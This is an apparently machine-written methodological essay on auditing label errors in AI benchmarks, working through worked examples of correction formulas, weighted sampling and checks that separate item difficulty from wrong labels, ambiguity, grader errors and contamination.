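Reviewers also need to answer before they see the label. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) measured how much a suggestion influences annotators who classify objects in photographs. Showing annotators a suggested class raised its share of the votes by 16.8 points for kitchen objects in the COCO dataset and by 7.0 points in Pascal VOC, but had no such effect in KITTI, a dataset of street scenes. Because the effect varies between datasets, it may not cancel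 out when researchers compare X with Y.

A reviewer who disagrees with the label may be wrong, so the audit needs a second stage. In *RITE* (2026), a study of how AI agents handle faulty tools, annotators finalized their first judgements before seeing the automatic labels and the reasons for them. The study uses these blind judgements as its main evidence because the reasons may have influenced the annotators' later judgements. For X and Y, reviewers could next see the label and the model's answer in random order, without knowing which is which, and decide whether either is right.

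An audit will leave some items undecided. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) argues that telling a very hard problem from an underspecified or impossible one requires solving it or nearly solving it. *HLE-Verified* (2026) systematically reviewed the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam and still listed 689 as uncertain. An audit should report two estimates, one that counts all undecided labels as right and one that counts them all as wrong.

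Guo's audit of ImageNet-A and the part of ImageNet-Hard that doesn't come from ImageNet shows how planted errors work. One annotator judged 450 images in shuffled order, made up of 200 from each benchmark, 20 repeats, and 30 ImageNet photographs whose labels two earlier relabellings had agreed on. Half of those 30 photographs were deliberately shown with wrong labels. The annotator reached a decision on 14 of the 15 wrong labels and accepted 4 of them, but rejected none of the correct ones.

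These results give a correction. If reviewers miss a share m of the wrong labels and reject a share f of the right ones, the true error rate is

e = (observed rate − f)/(1 − m − f).

For the ImageNet-Hard images, the correction raised the estimate from 41% to 57%. With so few planted errors, the 95% interval runs from 40% to 90%. With 100 planted errors, a miss rate of 10% would have a standard error of 3 points. The planted errors should also resemble real ones, because a reviewer is more likely to notice a random wrong label than a plausible one.

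### The division for X and Y

Suppose reviewers audit 400 items from each dataset and find 4 wrong labels in X and 48 in Y, so e is 1% in X and 12% in Y. The model matches about 5% of the wrong labels, or two or three of the 48. Every item is well posed, and the reviewers make no mistakes. The accuracy equation then gives

a_X = (0.90 − 0.01 × 0.05)/(1 − 0.01) = 0.8995/0.99 = 90.9%

a_Y = (0.75 − 0.12 × 0.05)/(1 − 0.12) = 0.7440/0.88 = 84.5%.

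Before rounding, the difference is 6.3 points. This is the part of the gap that remains on correctly labelled items, and label errors account for the other 8.7 points. To see where the 8.7 comes from, write each score as A = a − e(a − r) and subtract:

A_X − A_Y = (a_X − a_Y) + [e_Y(a_Y − r) − e_X(a_X − r)]

15.00 = 6.31 + [9.55 − 0.86].

Wrong labels cost the model 9.55 points on Y but only 0.86 on X.

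The audit covered only a sample of Y, so Y's error rate is uncertain. The standard error is √(0.12 × 0.88/400), or 1.6 points, which gives a 95% interval from 8.8% to 15.2%.

| Wrong labels in Y | Accuracy on Y's correct labels | Gap that remains | Gap due to label errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.8% | 81.8% | 9.1 points | 5.9 points |
| 12.0% | 84.5% | 6.3 points | 8.7 points |
| 15.2% | 87.5% | 3.3 points | 11.7 points |

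The remaining gap is therefore between 3.3 and 9.1 points. This interval assumes exact values for X's error rate and r, but the audit only estimates them. Four errors in 400 items are compatible with a true error rate between about 0.3% and 2.5% in X, which would put a_X between 90.3% and 92.2%. If the model matched 2 of the 48 wrong labels in Y, r could be as high as 14%. With r at 14%, the remaining gap would be about 7.5 points.

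Reviewers' mistakes can matter more. If the reviewers missed wrong labels as often as Guo's annotator did (4 in 14), the true error rates would be 1.4% in X and 16.8% in Y, and only 2.1 points of the gap would remain. If they wrongly rejected 1% of correct labels, they would mark an average of about four correct labels as errors among X's 400 items, as many errors as the audit found there in total.

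Scoring the model on only the verified items checks this result without using r. The audit verified 396 labels in X and 352 in Y. If the model scores 90.9% and 84.5% on these, the gap is again about 6.3 points, with a standard error of 2.4 points and a 95% interval from about 1.6 to 11.0. The accuracy equation gives a narrower interval when the datasets are much larger than the samples, because it uses the model's score on every item. If the two methods give very different results, the auditors may have drawn an unrepresentative sample or recorded some results incorrectly.

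Harder questions account for only part of the 6.3 points. If contamination raises the model's score on X's correctly labelled items by 3 points, difficulty explains only about 3.3 points. Benchmarks also often differ in their mix of easy and hard items. Sun and colleagues examined 25 benchmarks in seven fields and found that difficulty was often spread unevenly, with few or no items covering large ranges.

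### What can make the division wrong

Ambiguous items don't behave like wrong labels, because a model may match the recorded answer to an ambiguous item about half the time. If a share g of the items is ambiguous and the model passes a share q of them, the equation becomes

a = (A − e·r − g·q)/(1 − e − g).

Suppose 48 of Y's 400 audited items have wrong labels, another 32 are ambiguous, and the model passes half of the ambiguous ones. Its accuracy on the sound items is then 88.0%, which leaves a gap of 2.9 points. If the auditors treated all 80 items as wrong labels with r at 5%, they would get 92.5% and conclude that Y is easier than X. They should therefore count ambiguous items separately and measure the model's pass rate on them.

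On some tasks, ambiguity is too common to treat as an exception. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) estimates that at least a third of the error on GoEmotions, a set of comments labelled with emotions, is unavoidable because annotators disagree. For such datasets, researchers can compare a model's probabilities with the spread of human answers. Penquitt and colleagues did this for object detection, with at least 11 annotators per object.

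Wrong labels may also be concentrated on hard items. Chew and colleagues include item difficulty among the causes of annotators' mistakes, since even careful people misjudge a blurred picture. Removing the mislabelled items then leaves an easier set. Suppose Y has 700 easy items and 300 hard ones, and all 120 wrong labels are on hard items. A model that gets 95% of the easy items and 44% of the hard ones right will score about 84.5% on the 880 correctly labelled items. If auditors corrected the 120 labels, it would score about 80% on all 1,000, and the gap to X would be about 11 points instead of 6.3. Auditors can detect this by correcting the labels in their sample and scoring the model on the corrected items too.

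The match rate r also differs between models, so the score gap has to be divided separately for each one. The unusual reward model in Land and Bikel's study had an r of 78%, against 38% for its peers. If they all scored 75% on Y, accuracy on the correctly labelled items would be 74.6% for the unusual model and 80.0% for its peers. On X, where only 1% of labels are wrong, the same difference in r would change a_X by only 0.4 points.

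### Reviewing suspicious items more often

Random samples are inefficient when errors are rare. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) gives an example in which 13% of postings belong to a category, and an AI labeller misses 55% of those. A random sample of 250 postings would contain only about 18 of the missed postings, and the precision of the corrected result would depend on them.

Auditors can instead sample suspicious items at a higher rate and give each of them less weight. Suppose Y has 20,000 items, and several strong models contradict the label on 4,000 of them. The auditors review 200 of these and 200 of the other 16,000.

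| Group | Items in Y | Reviewed | Wrong labels found | Items represented by each review | Estimated wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 4,000 | 200 | 88 | 20 | 1,760 |
| Others | 16,000 | 200 | 8 | 80 | 640 |

The estimated total is 2,400 errors, or 12% of Y. Without the weights, the estimate would be 24% (96 errors in 400 reviews). If the auditors had reviewed no items from the larger group, they would have missed its 640 errors and estimated 8.8%. Every item therefore needs some chance of selection. The weighted estimate has a standard error of 1.3 points, compared with 1.6 for a simple random sample of 400. A simple random sample would need about 610 reviews to be as precise.

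The match rate r needs the same weights. Wrong labels that the model matched are probably more common in the larger group, where the strong models didn't contradict the label, so an unweighted estimate of r would be too low.

Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*, developed a method that adjusts the sampling during the audit. They tested it mainly on 33,403 species labels from wildlife records in Kenya. Errors in these labels can affect conservation payments. They grouped the records by label and camera station, then repeated three steps.

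1. Predict each group's error rate p from the expert checks so far.
2. Choose a group at random, with a probability based largely on M√(p(1 − p)), where M is the number of unchecked records in the group. This favours large groups and those whose labels are most uncertain. Part of the probability depends on M alone, so every unchecked record can still be chosen.
3. Have an expert check a random record from that group, then weight the difference between the result and the prediction by the inverse of the record's chance of selection.

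Poor predictions make the estimate less precise but don't bias it. The confidence interval is designed to stay valid no matter when the auditor stops sampling, unlike an ordinary interval, which can be misleading if someone keeps sampling until the result looks good.

To estimate the share of wrong Kenyan labels to within 2 points, the method needed a median of 603 expert checks, 26% fewer than the 814 needed with random selection. The reduction was 19% on CIFAR-10N, a set of small images with crowd workers' labels, but only 9% on ImageNet labels and 4% on CleanCoNLL, a set of names in news text. Lin and colleagues say the gains depend on how much uncertainty differs between groups. They also treat the experts' verdicts as correct, so such an audit still needs planted errors.

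### Which cause fits which result

Other checks can support or contradict the division. The table shows the typical result of each check if a single cause produced the gap between X and Y. It lists contamination for X, which has the higher score, because contamination usually raises a score.

| Check | Y is harder | Y has more wrong labels | Y has more ambiguous items | The grader rejects correct answers in Y | X is contaminated |
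|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs | Some items fail every time, others only sometimes | Mislabelled items fail nearly every time | Answers may switch between defensible options | Answers in certain forms always fail | Success on X is stable |
| Strong models' answers to failed items | Often differ, but may share a mistake | Often agree on an answer other than the label | Split between defensible answers | Mean the same as the label | Match many labels in X, perhaps even wrong ones |
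| People who cannot see the labels | Score lower on Y if it is also hard for people | Agree on answers other than the labels | Disagree with each other | Give correct answers that the grader also rejects | Score about the same on both |
| Expert audit | Labels are right | Labels are wrong | Several answers are defensible | Label and rejected answer are both right | Labels are right |
| Regrading the same answers | Little change | Y's score rises with corrected labels | Y's score rises if any defensible answer counts | Y's score rises with a better grader | Little change |
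| New items made by the same recipe | Y's score stays low | Y's score stays low | Y's score stays low | Y's score stays low | X's score falls |

Regrading the answers can identify wrong labels, ambiguity and grader errors, but it can't separate difficulty from contamination. New items for X can separate the two if they are as hard and as well labelled as the old ones. Real gaps often have several causes, so the results are more likely to match a mixture of columns than a single one.

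### When the checks conflict

Suppose a model gives the same answer to an item in all ten runs, the answer doesn't match the label, and 95 of 100 people agree with the label. The human agreement suggests that the item is just hard for the model, although the repeated mismatch could also mean that the label is wrong. The human evidence is usually stronger because the people answered separately, while the ten runs may repeat one mistake.

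There are two exceptions. First, the model's answer may mean the same as the label but take a form that the grader rejects, which anyone can check by reading it. Second, the people may share a misconception. For example, many people may choose Mercury as the hottest planet in the solar system because it is closest to the Sun. If the label is also Mercury, a model that correctly answers Venus will fail every time. More votes from the same kind of people wouldn't reveal this error, but an expert or a reference book would.

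A different conflict arises if people who can't see the labels score 95% on both datasets, but the audit finds that 12% of Y's labels are wrong. If they answer 97% of the correctly labelled items correctly and match 5% of the wrong labels, they should score only about 86% on Y. To reach 95%, they would have to match about 80% of the wrong labels. They may be making the same mistakes as the original labellers, which is plausible if both groups are crowd workers. Or the auditors may have rejected correct labels, perhaps because the model's answers influenced them.

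New expert answers to the 48 disputed items can settle this, though averages can't. The experts should not see the labels, the model's answers or the first verdicts, and the disputed items should be mixed with items whose labels nobody disputes. If the experts' answers differ from most of the 48 labels, the human score of 95% mainly reflects shared mistakes. If their answers match most of the labels, the audit overestimated e, and more than 6.3 points of the gap remain on correctly labelled items.
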